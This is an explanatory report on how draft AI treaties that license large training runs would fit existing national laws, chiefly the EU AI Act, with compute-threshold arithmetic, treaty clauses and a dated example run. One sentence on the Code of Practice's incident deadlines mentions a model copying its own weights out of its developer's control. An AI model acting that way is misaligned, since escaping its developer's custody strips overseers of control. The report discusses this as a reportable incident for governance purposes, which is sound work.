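# Fitting treaty licensing duties onto existing national frontier AI laws

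## How a treaty duty reaches a private AI developer

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Union, China and a few US states have such laws. Most require a company to report on its work or publish its safety practices, and some make it wait for a review.

Researchers have also drafted treaties that would go further, requiring each member state to declare large training runs (the weeks or months of computing that turn data into a model) to an international body, allow them only after review, and stop any that lacked permission. No treaty of this kind is in force. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty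 AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), signing it creates no duties specific to general-purpose models.

A state that joined one of the stricter treaties would start from its existing laws. The amount of new law it would need depends on how a treaty duty becomes binding on a company.

### Why the treaty alone is not enough

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states and makes it binding on the states that are party to it. An AI company is not a party, so if it starts a forbidden training run, the other members have a complaint against the state where the run takes place. Article 27 bars states from using internal law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, so that state cannot argue that its own law gave it no power to intervene. A state that has not joined the treaty owes nothing under it unless it consents.

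The draft AI treaties follow this pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses its training rules to "Each Party", which must report large training runs and must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits. A company is covered only as one of those entities. Domestic law would still have to specify which office the company must inform, by what date, and what happens if it doesn't.

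Courts in some countries can apply a sufficiently precise treaty clause directly, without a statute, but a clause addressed to states gives them little to apply to a company. Some lawyers also hold that states must act even without a new treaty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI through a legal framework that covers the licensing and supervision of dangerous activities. It is uncertain whether courts would extend that duty to AI. Even if they did, the duty would fall on the state, which would still have to legislate.

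### The chain in a working treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model because it extends well into private industry. It bans chemical weapons and also subjects ordinary chemical plants to monitoring. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, gives this coverage of private firms as one reason national measures matter so much.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW reproduces in a paper on national implementation, requires each state to prohibit people and companies ("natural and legal persons") on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The state must back the prohibition with criminal law.

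The state then passes implementing legislation, the national law that carries out the treaty. The OPCW (2014) offers a model law that governments can adapt, which includes a general ban on developing, producing or stockpiling chemical weapons. A separate OPCW checklist matches treaty clauses to the provisions the statute must contain, including requirements to report transfers of chemicals the treaty controls.

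The state must then designate a national authority, the office that carries out the treaty's duties at home and deals with the international body. The OPCW notes that one or two people inside an existing ministry can be enough for a country with little chemical industry, while a country with a large industry may need a standalone agency.

India's bill to implement the convention shows how the last two steps fit together. According to the summary on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, firms engaged in relevant activities must register with a registration authority. The National Authority collects the firms' data, checks it for accuracy and completeness, makes India's declarations to the OPCW, and coordinates the international inspectors' visits.

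In the AI equivalent, a developer planning a large training run would send a report or an application to a national AI office. The office would check it, approve or refuse it if the treaty required a decision, and send a declaration to the international body. A state could have most of this system in place and still not meet its treaty duties. For example, its statute might let the office receive reports but not refuse a run, or protect the company's information so strictly that the office could not send it abroad.

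VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, guidance from a non-profit that helps governments carry out treaties, explains that ratification binds the state, which must then implement the treaty's requirements. Some states have not finished this step. Of the 193 member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW (2024) counted 128 with laws covering all the initial measures and 36 with laws covering some of them. The other 29 had yet to adopt legislation or submit it, more than a quarter of a century after the convention took effect.

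A domestic regulator has authority over companies at home but little beyond the border, whereas a treaty's verification body could inspect companies in all the signatory states, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out. An AI treaty would need both, because the international inspectors would depend on national law for access to companies.

### Notification, declaration, registration and licence

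Four words for official paperwork are easy to confuse, and the differences decide whether a national law could satisfy a treaty.

A notification is a report that a national or EU law requires a developer to make to a public authority. It informs the authority but doesn't give it a say over what is reported, just as telling the town hall about a new address doesn't give it a say over the move.

A declaration is a report that a treaty requires a state to make to an international body about activities under its jurisdiction. An employer does something similar when it tells the tax office what it paid its staff. The employer reports other people's income and is responsible for the figures.

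Registration means entry in an official list. Some registers accept any complete form, while others admit an applicant only after an examination. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety* treats registration as a form of authorization, alongside licensing and certification, and uses notification as a separate term. China has both kinds of procedure for AI. Algorithm filing records a service, while generative AI registration in practice follows a review before public launch.

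A licence, or prior authorization, is permission that a developer must hold before it acts and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. The IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* describes a licence as a legal document from the regulator that authorizes creating a nuclear installation and carrying out specified activities.

If the authority never replies, a developer that only has to notify it can go ahead, but one that needs a licence has to wait. This is a practical way to tell a notification from a licence.

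### When in a model's life a duty can bite

A duty can apply while the developer plans a training run, during training, during internal deployment (when the developer uses the finished model in-house, before or without releasing it), or at public release. When a duty applies earlier, the authority can prevent more but has less to examine.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out what a developer is likely to know at each point up to the end of training. The timings are estimates because companies disclose little about how they work.

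| Point in development | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, maximum computing power available |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Model architecture, rough size, amount of training data |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Architecture and settings that have worked in small trials |
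| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and hardware |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically after 2 to 6 months | Final amount of computing |

Erben and colleagues favoured notification when the developer commits its resources, because the estimate is by then reliable and most of the money is still unspent. Elsewhere in the study they put this moment three to four weeks before training, though the dates are approximate. Notification then may be early enough for an authority that only wants to know about the run, but it leaves very little time to decide whether to approve it. A treaty with prior authorization would probably have to require the application earlier, when the developer's figures are still rough, or make the developer leave expensive hardware idle while it waits.

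During training, an authority can ask for progress reports or order a pause if the law gives it that power. Internal deployment is harder to see from outside. A company's staff may rely on a model daily before its release, but a law that takes effect only at public release does not cover that use. Release can also happen in stages. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave its Mythos model only a restricted release. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A check at general release would have come after the model had that ability and some outsiders had access to it.

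Lawmakers can make a developer's duties begin earlier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run, the long first phase that gives a model its general abilities. They treat the same developer's later work on the model as part of that model.

### Measuring a training run before it happens

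A duty that applies before training needs a measure that is available by then. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but its developer can estimate how much computation the training run will take. This is why both the laws and the draft treaties rely on training compute.

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a run. It is different from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. (The two are easy to mix up: CSIS glosses the legal thresholds as operations per second, although the thresholds count a total.)

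For most large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two to run the model forward and produce a prediction, and about four to work backward through the model and find out how each parameter should change.

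The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This model is small by current standards, but it would still need advance approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues, where monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP. The EU's presumption of systemic risk starts a thousand times higher, at 10^25 FLOP.

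The formula gives results close to those of more detailed calculations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Some models need an adjustment. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count.

A second way to calculate the same total is to multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. An authority with both figures can check one against the other. Erben and colleagues report that the two results can differ by a factor of two for innocent reasons, but they would treat a mismatch of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. The comparison would not catch a developer that falsified both sets of figures consistently.

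Deciding what computation to count is harder. Developers now use substantial computation after pre-training, and Erben and colleagues cite a share of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The European Commission wants developers to count this computation, along with any used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, and accepts an error margin of 30%. A training run planned to stay safely below a threshold can therefore end up above it. Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of ability.

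### The laws in question and the evidence about them

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the risks. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, is a disclosure law. It requires developers to publish their safety practices, but they don't need permission to proceed. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. Illinois's S.B. 315 also requires third-party evaluation, which CSIS notes is optional in California and New York. China combines algorithm filing with generative AI registration. US federal review relies on a voluntary framework from June 2026 and on agreements under which five companies let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release.

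The natural place to start is the wording of these laws, which sets out what an authority may demand, refuse or stop. The OPCW likewise advises new members to review their existing legislation first. But one needs the operating record of reports filed, launches delayed and fines imposed to tell whether an office has the staff to read what it receives, or has ever used a power the law gives it. Most of the frontier AI laws are so new that a thin record may reflect their age more than their design.

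Counting the models above each threshold shows which developers a law covers. A strict licensing rule would be of little use to a treaty if most of the training runs the treaty covered fell below the national threshold. These counts are somewhat uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

Finally, earlier treaties show what governments have managed to do, how long it took, and which duties they left undone. The chemical weapons case is encouraging because states extended treaty duties to private firms, through offices of very different sizes. It is a weaker guide to timing, because a chemical plant stays in one place for decades, while a training run may be over in two months.

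## What draft AI treaties would require a state to do

The agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains the most detailed duties. MIRI is a research group that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task) until it is safe to do so. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 presents the agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

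The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a researchers' illustration that no government has negotiated. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues also call their numerical thresholds guesses. Negotiators would probably change the numbers and much of the wording, so the kinds of duty in the draft matter more than the exact text.

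### A ban with a licensed band beneath it

Article IV of the agreement requires each state to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is lower because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download and cannot be recalled, but states could still stop developers from improving them much.

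Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no report or approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would reach that level in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab, so some academic projects would need permission too. The definitions on the *If Anyone Builds It* website also count fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model on new data) as a training run.

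Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer may train a model only with permission. The process has five steps:

1. Before the run starts, the state reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, the international office that would administer the agreement. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total compute.
2. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure channel. The body can refuse the run if they don't get enough access.
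3. Inspectors from the United States and China, physically present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the body can monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model.
5. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can order a pause of that run or of a whole class of runs.

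The body can also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology, and these can go above 10^24 FLOP.

The rule on approval seems to have become stricter over time. In the website version of Article IV, which appears to be older, 30 days of silence from the international body counted as approval, although the body could extend the period as often as it liked. A national law that let a run go ahead unless an official objected might have fitted that rule, but it would not fit the published agreement, which requires written approval. One passage of the published commentary describes the band as "reporting but not approval", which contradicts the article. The conference version of July 2026 and MIRI's summary both confirm that approval is necessary.

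### What the state itself would have to set up

The agreement has little on national legislation for training. Only Article IX expressly calls for a domestic agency and new statutes, and it concerns research. Scher and colleagues want to restrict work on better AI algorithms and chips, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Under the article, each state must create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers, penalises prohibited research and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. The state must also pass or amend the statutes the agency needs to impose these penalties.

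Article IV has no equivalent for training. The state would still need a training statute, because the agreement does not bind developers. The simplest arrangement would be to give the Article IX agency both jobs. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same agreement, is just as brief on this point, saying only that states implement the measures at home and accept international verification.

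A statute aimed only at AI developers would be too narrow, because Article V concerns chips, which may belong to a cloud company or a university. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It must give the international body a register of the chips, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and wait for approval. Private owners could keep their chips, but the state would need legal power to demand this information from them and, for small clusters, to make them move the hardware.

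The head of the international body can also change the thresholds immediately under Article III if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approves it for longer. If a national statute fixed the limit at 10^24 FLOP and only parliament could amend it, the state might be in breach of the agreement before parliament had met. A better statute would refer to the treaty thresholds in force at the time or let a minister update the limit.

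### Drafts that leave the decision to national bodies

An older draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), has the same basic structure but leaves licensing between its two compute limits to the states. It proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21 FLOP upward. Anyone developing or using a system between those limits would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards, such as information security rules or third-party audits. National authorities would judge whether they were, because the draft creates no international agency and only commits states to negotiate one.

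In some respects this older draft is stricter than the agreement by Scher and colleagues. It also bans possessing and using systems above the limit, so a state would have to take existing large models out of service, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them. Each state must also prepare an emergency plan and test it regularly, to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crosses the limit, so having an unused legal power to stop training runs would not be enough.

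*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and recommends its own "conditional" treaty. The treaty would not ban development above its compute threshold, which would be set by AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have created to test advanced models. Developers above the threshold would have to let public evaluators with access to their models' inner workings test the models at intervals during development. Accredited private firms could audit the developers' security and management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused.

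This is close to a licence for frontier development. Reviewers examine the most powerful models, and the developers may continue if the reviewers are satisfied. Scher and colleagues' agreement would instead prohibit frontier training runs, apart from special exceptions, and require licences for smaller runs.

The conditional treaty does not make clear whether a developer would need permission to start training. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which resembles a licensing requirement, but the tests take place during development and the remedy is a pause. A 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, one of those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, is more explicit. It suggested that firms should need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and that cloud companies could refuse to serve firms without one.

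Frontier licensing requires officials to judge how dangerous a model is, and the tools for that are weak. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's own institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A ban based on compute avoids much of this problem, since inspectors mostly have to check the size of the training run and the techniques in the code. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. The compute-based ban they propose would stop large runs whether or not the resulting model would have been dangerous.

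### Whose permission counts

Suppose a company in France planned a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP under the agreement by Scher and colleagues. A French office could examine the application first and refuse it, but it could not authorise the run, because that requires written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors. Any French permit would have to be conditional on that approval, and would have to lapse or be suspended if the international body ordered a pause. The United States and China would likewise each need approval from the other's inspectors for runs at home.

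This could be awkward for a country whose law entitles applicants to a permit once they meet fixed conditions. A company might win its permit in court while the international inspectors still withheld approval. To avoid that, the statute would have to make their approval one of the conditions.

Under the conditional treaty, a national institute could make the decision itself, but other countries would have to trust it. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine a model in depth only if the developer is in its own country, so they conclude that institutes would probably need to recognise each other's results. National law would then have to let an office act on a foreign institute's finding.

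### Seven tests for a national law

The duties in the drafts can be turned into seven tests for an existing law. The clauses in the table come from the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has the most specific wording.

| Test | What the national law must do | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Make developers report a run before it starts | Article IV(2) |
| Content | Make them supply code, data and a compute estimate | Article IV(2)(a) |
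| Permission | Forbid the run until approval arrives | Article IV(2)(b) |
| Power to stop | Let an authority halt a run and penalise the developer | Article IV(2)(e) and (g); penalties by analogy with Article IX(1)(b) |
| Coverage | Bind every developer, including the state | Article IV(1) and (2) |
| Inspection | Give international inspectors access to sites, chips and data | Articles IV(2), VII(1) and X(3) |
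| Onward reporting | Let the authority send what it learns to the international body | Articles IV(2) and V(5) |

The agreement requires a report before the run begins but does not say how many days before, so a law could meet the requirement and still leave inspectors too little time to review the code and data. The website version sets 30 days, which is longer than the gap Erben and colleagues estimate between a developer's final commitment of resources and the start of training.

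The content test requires inspectors to compare the code itself with the list of approved techniques, so a description of the developer's safety practices would not meet it.

The penalties in the fourth test have a weaker basis in the text than the power to stop a run. Article IV requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the international body approves. Article IX requires penalties only for prohibited research. It seems reasonable to extend them to training, since a company could otherwise ignore an order to stop without penalty. Miotti and Wasil's draft supports this reading by obliging states to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the whole treaty.

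A state would have to cover its own AI projects as well as private ones. Scher and colleagues apply the reporting duty to runs by the state and by any entity in its jurisdiction, Miotti and Wasil name both civilian and military development, and Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would "ideally" cover both. A national law that exempts defence work would therefore fall short. Scher and colleagues keep sensitive sites under the agreement but allow less intrusive checks there, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

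Inspection duties go well beyond a regulator's right to ask for documents. States must accept continuous on-site checks of how the chips in declared facilities are used. They must also admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. Miotti and Wasil ask much less of states, requiring them only to negotiate a procedure for independent evaluators.

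Whether officials can pass companies' information to the international body depends on national confidentiality law. Under the website version, the body kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. The published agreement requires it to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A national law that lets officials share trade secrets with an international organisation, but not with foreign governments, might no longer be enough.

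### If a treaty required only declarations

One could object that these tests assume a treaty few governments would sign. A milder treaty might only require states to declare large training runs. Scholefield and colleagues describe researchers who think binding agreements are not feasible for now and expect progress to come from voluntary commitments and statements of principle. Even MIRI doesn't expect states to adopt its full agreement immediately. In an early stage of its suggested path, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs begin and periodically disclose information about their most consequential systems.

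Under such a treaty, the permission test would not apply, and the law would not need a power to halt runs. It would need inspection powers only if the treaty included some means of checking the declarations. It would still need a penalty for developers who failed to report, because the state could not declare runs it didn't know about. The timing test would apply only if states had to declare runs in advance, as in MIRI's early stage. If an annual return were enough, a developer could report after training.

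The content test would become much easier to meet. Scher and colleagues suggest that early disclosures could cover a system's purpose, abilities and hardware but leave out its algorithms, so the developer would not have to hand over its code. The tests for coverage and onward reporting would still apply, because a state can't make a complete declaration if some developers are exempt, and can't make one at all if its officials are not allowed to send the information abroad.

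None of the seven tests would apply to an even milder treaty like the Council of Europe's convention, which has no duties specific to general-purpose models.

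## The EU AI Act: notification without a permit

The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about their largest models, usually around the time training starts, but it never makes them wait for an answer. The Commission handles these rules through its AI Office. The duty falls on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based.

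### When the notice falls due

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission is reviewing, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 52* of the European Commission's consolidated text requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

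That last phrase makes notification due months earlier. Companies reserve computing power before they begin, so they can normally tell in advance whether a run will pass the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects providers, in its guidelines, to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and to notify within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. If the estimate falls short, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, and notify if the total later passes the threshold.

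The notice can still arrive after training has begun, because the two weeks are counted from the estimate and the Act sets no deadline based on when training starts. A provider that finished its estimate a week before training could notify a week into it, although the requirement to notify "without delay" weighs against using the full two weeks. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union could reach a different one.

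The notice can be short. The Commission expects a compute estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how the provider reached it. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* prescribes a secure platform called EU SEND for sending the notice, as well as incident reports and safety documents. At this stage the Commission receives no code, training data or safety plan.

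### Disputing the classification

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The European Commission also strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. A provider that contests the classification may therefore send much more technical information than one that accepts it.

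A company's existing or planned safeguards do not count as a reason for exemption, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so exemption should become easier to get for a model just above 10^25 FLOP as the most advanced models improve.

Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

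The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria include the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Designation can cover models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but most of this evidence exists only after training. A provider with new reasons may ask for a reassessment after six months. If a provider fails to give a required notification for a model, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider.

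### What the provider then owes

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

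It is not entirely clear when these duties begin. The Commission's guidelines apply them once the model meets the condition, which for most providers means crossing 10^25 FLOP. But the guidelines also call for risk assessment throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins with pre-training, so a cautious provider would start complying then.

The Act leaves the details to the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into documents with deadlines. Companies that don't sign the Code must show the AI Office how else they comply and, according to the Commission's guidelines, may receive more requests for information.

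Signatories first write a framework, a document that describes how the company will judge and control risk across its models. It defines tiers of dangerous capability, explains which tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, and estimates when one of the company's models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

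The second document is a model report, which covers a single model in more depth. It contains the company's case for why the risks are acceptable, its evaluation results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, any reports from outside evaluators, and a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The deadline matters most for a treaty, because the report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may first see it on launch day. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

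The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights out of the company's control), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The Code also commits signatories to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable (Samwald et al.). Because this commitment covers training as well as release, it is the closest thing in the EU system to a condition on a training run. But the company sets and applies the criteria, and no official has to agree before it continues.

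### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers range from requesting documents to taking a model off the market. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission require the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the Board, where the member states sit, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

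*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators demand access to source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

*Article 93* of the European Commission's text allows the Commission to "request" that a provider mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also request that the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under *Article 101*, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

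A fine of 3% of turnover is a serious threat to a large company. A company with a turnover below €500 million faces a fine of at most €15 million. A training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, according to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the European Commission cites. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore spend more on the run than the largest single fine it could face.

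The implementing regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it has made a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission based the regulation on two clauses that authorise it to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. A provider that received such an order might argue in court that those clauses do not authorise the Commission to ban a launch.

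Providers' duties and the Commission's power to decide on classification have applied since 2 August 2025. The powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines have applied since 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation took effect a few days later. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's consolidated text includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, and marks no changes in Articles 52, 91, 92, 93 or 101.

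In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice", with its formal powers available if those talks fall short.

### One training run, by date

Suppose a lab in France has signed the Code and plans a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, from 1 March to 30 June 2027. It settles the final figures on 22 February and hopes to release the model in the EU on 1 September. At a steady pace, the run crosses 10^25 FLOP around 8 May.

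Because this run is above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban it unless the international body made an exception. To allow a comparison of procedures, the right-hand column shows a hypothetical treaty that licenses runs of this size through the steps their agreement applies to smaller ones, with the 30 days' notice from the website version.

| Date | Under the AI Act and the Code | Under a licensing treaty |
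|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2027 | Nothing due | France must have sent the international body the code, the data and a compute estimate, so the lab must have applied to a French office earlier |
| 22 February | Final estimate is above the threshold, and the two weeks begin | Inspectors review the application |
| 1 March | The lab may start training | The lab may start only with the inspectors' written approval |
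| About 8 March | Last day to notify the Commission | The international body can monitor the run, ask for checkpoints and order a pause |
| 5 April | Last day to approve the framework, if the lab notified on 8 March; the AI Office must have it by 12 April | Monitoring continues |
| About 8 May | The model crosses 10^25 FLOP; the Article 55 duties apply from now at the latest, with no second notice | Nothing new, if the approved estimate covers the whole run |
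| 1 September | Full risk assessment complete and model report due; the lab may release the model | No licensing step at release |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepted a delay | Nothing due |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated model report due, if the model is still among the lab's most capable and no exception applies | Nothing due |

The treaty's first deadline comes 37 days before the last day for notifying the Commission and more than three weeks before the lab settles its figures. If the lab waited until 22 February to apply, it could not begin before 24 March.

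If the lab had instead planned a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decided in May to extend it past the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, by which time the run might be almost finished. Under the treaty, it would need approval for the larger run before continuing.

If the lab did not offer the model in the EU, most entries in the middle column would no longer apply, but the right-hand column would stay the same because the run would still take place in France.

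### The Act against the seven tests

| Test | What the Act provides | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the condition | Partly, since notice can follow the start |
| Content | Compute estimate at first; documents and code on request | Partly |
| Permission | No approval at any stage | No |
| Power to stop | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fines | For release, but not clearly for training |
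| Coverage | Providers that place models on the EU market, outside military and security uses | Partly |
| Inspection | Deep access for the Commission and its appointed experts | Partly, since international inspectors have no right of access |
| Onward reporting | A public list of models with systemic risk | Barely |

The power to stop is the hardest of these to judge. Every order that Article 93 names concerns a model's availability on the market. "Mitigation measures" might include a pause in training, since Article 55 covers risks from development, but the Act does not expressly say so. A provider could also point out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The European Commission acknowledges a general exemption for such work, but says the duties to notify and to manage risk necessarily extend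 to development. That reading is sensible, but a treaty duty to halt training runs should not depend on winning this argument in court.

Coverage is partial. The notification threshold is ten times the compute level at which the agreement's outright ban begins, so the whole band that the agreement would license falls below it. Providers of some smaller models do have duties under Articles 53 and 54. The Commission generally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The provider of such a model must keep technical documents on its architecture, training process and computing resources, which the AI Office can request. These would help an authority check a run afterwards. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this duty.

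Companies that modify somebody else's model are also mostly outside the rules. The Commission treats them as providers only if they use more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the limit on post-training in the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

Internal deployment is another weak point. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. An earlier Commission document suggested that even purely internal use of a systemic-risk model could count. Neither reading clearly covers a lab that uses its new model only at its offices outside the Union.

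The inspection powers would be easier to adapt. The Commission could perhaps appoint a treaty's inspectors as its independent experts, which would give them access to code and weights. But they would be working for the Commission and would have to keep what they learned confidential. Nothing in Article 52 or Articles 91 to 93 provides for reports to an international body, so the EU would need an express rule permitting such reports.

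A treaty that required only declarations would be much less demanding. The EU could meet most of it, for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, by requiring notification before training starts and allowing the Commission to pass the notice on. The Act would still not cover labs that train in Europe for customers elsewhere.

### Is notification plus recall a licence in effect?

A defender of the Act could reasonably say that the permission test is too formal. The Commission learns of a large model months before release. It can question the provider, examine the weights and, if it finds an infringement that threatens serious damage, block the launch. It can order a recall where "necessary and appropriate", and fine a company that refuses. A provider also breaks the law if it fails to reduce systemic risks adequately, so filing the right forms is no defence for a dangerous release.

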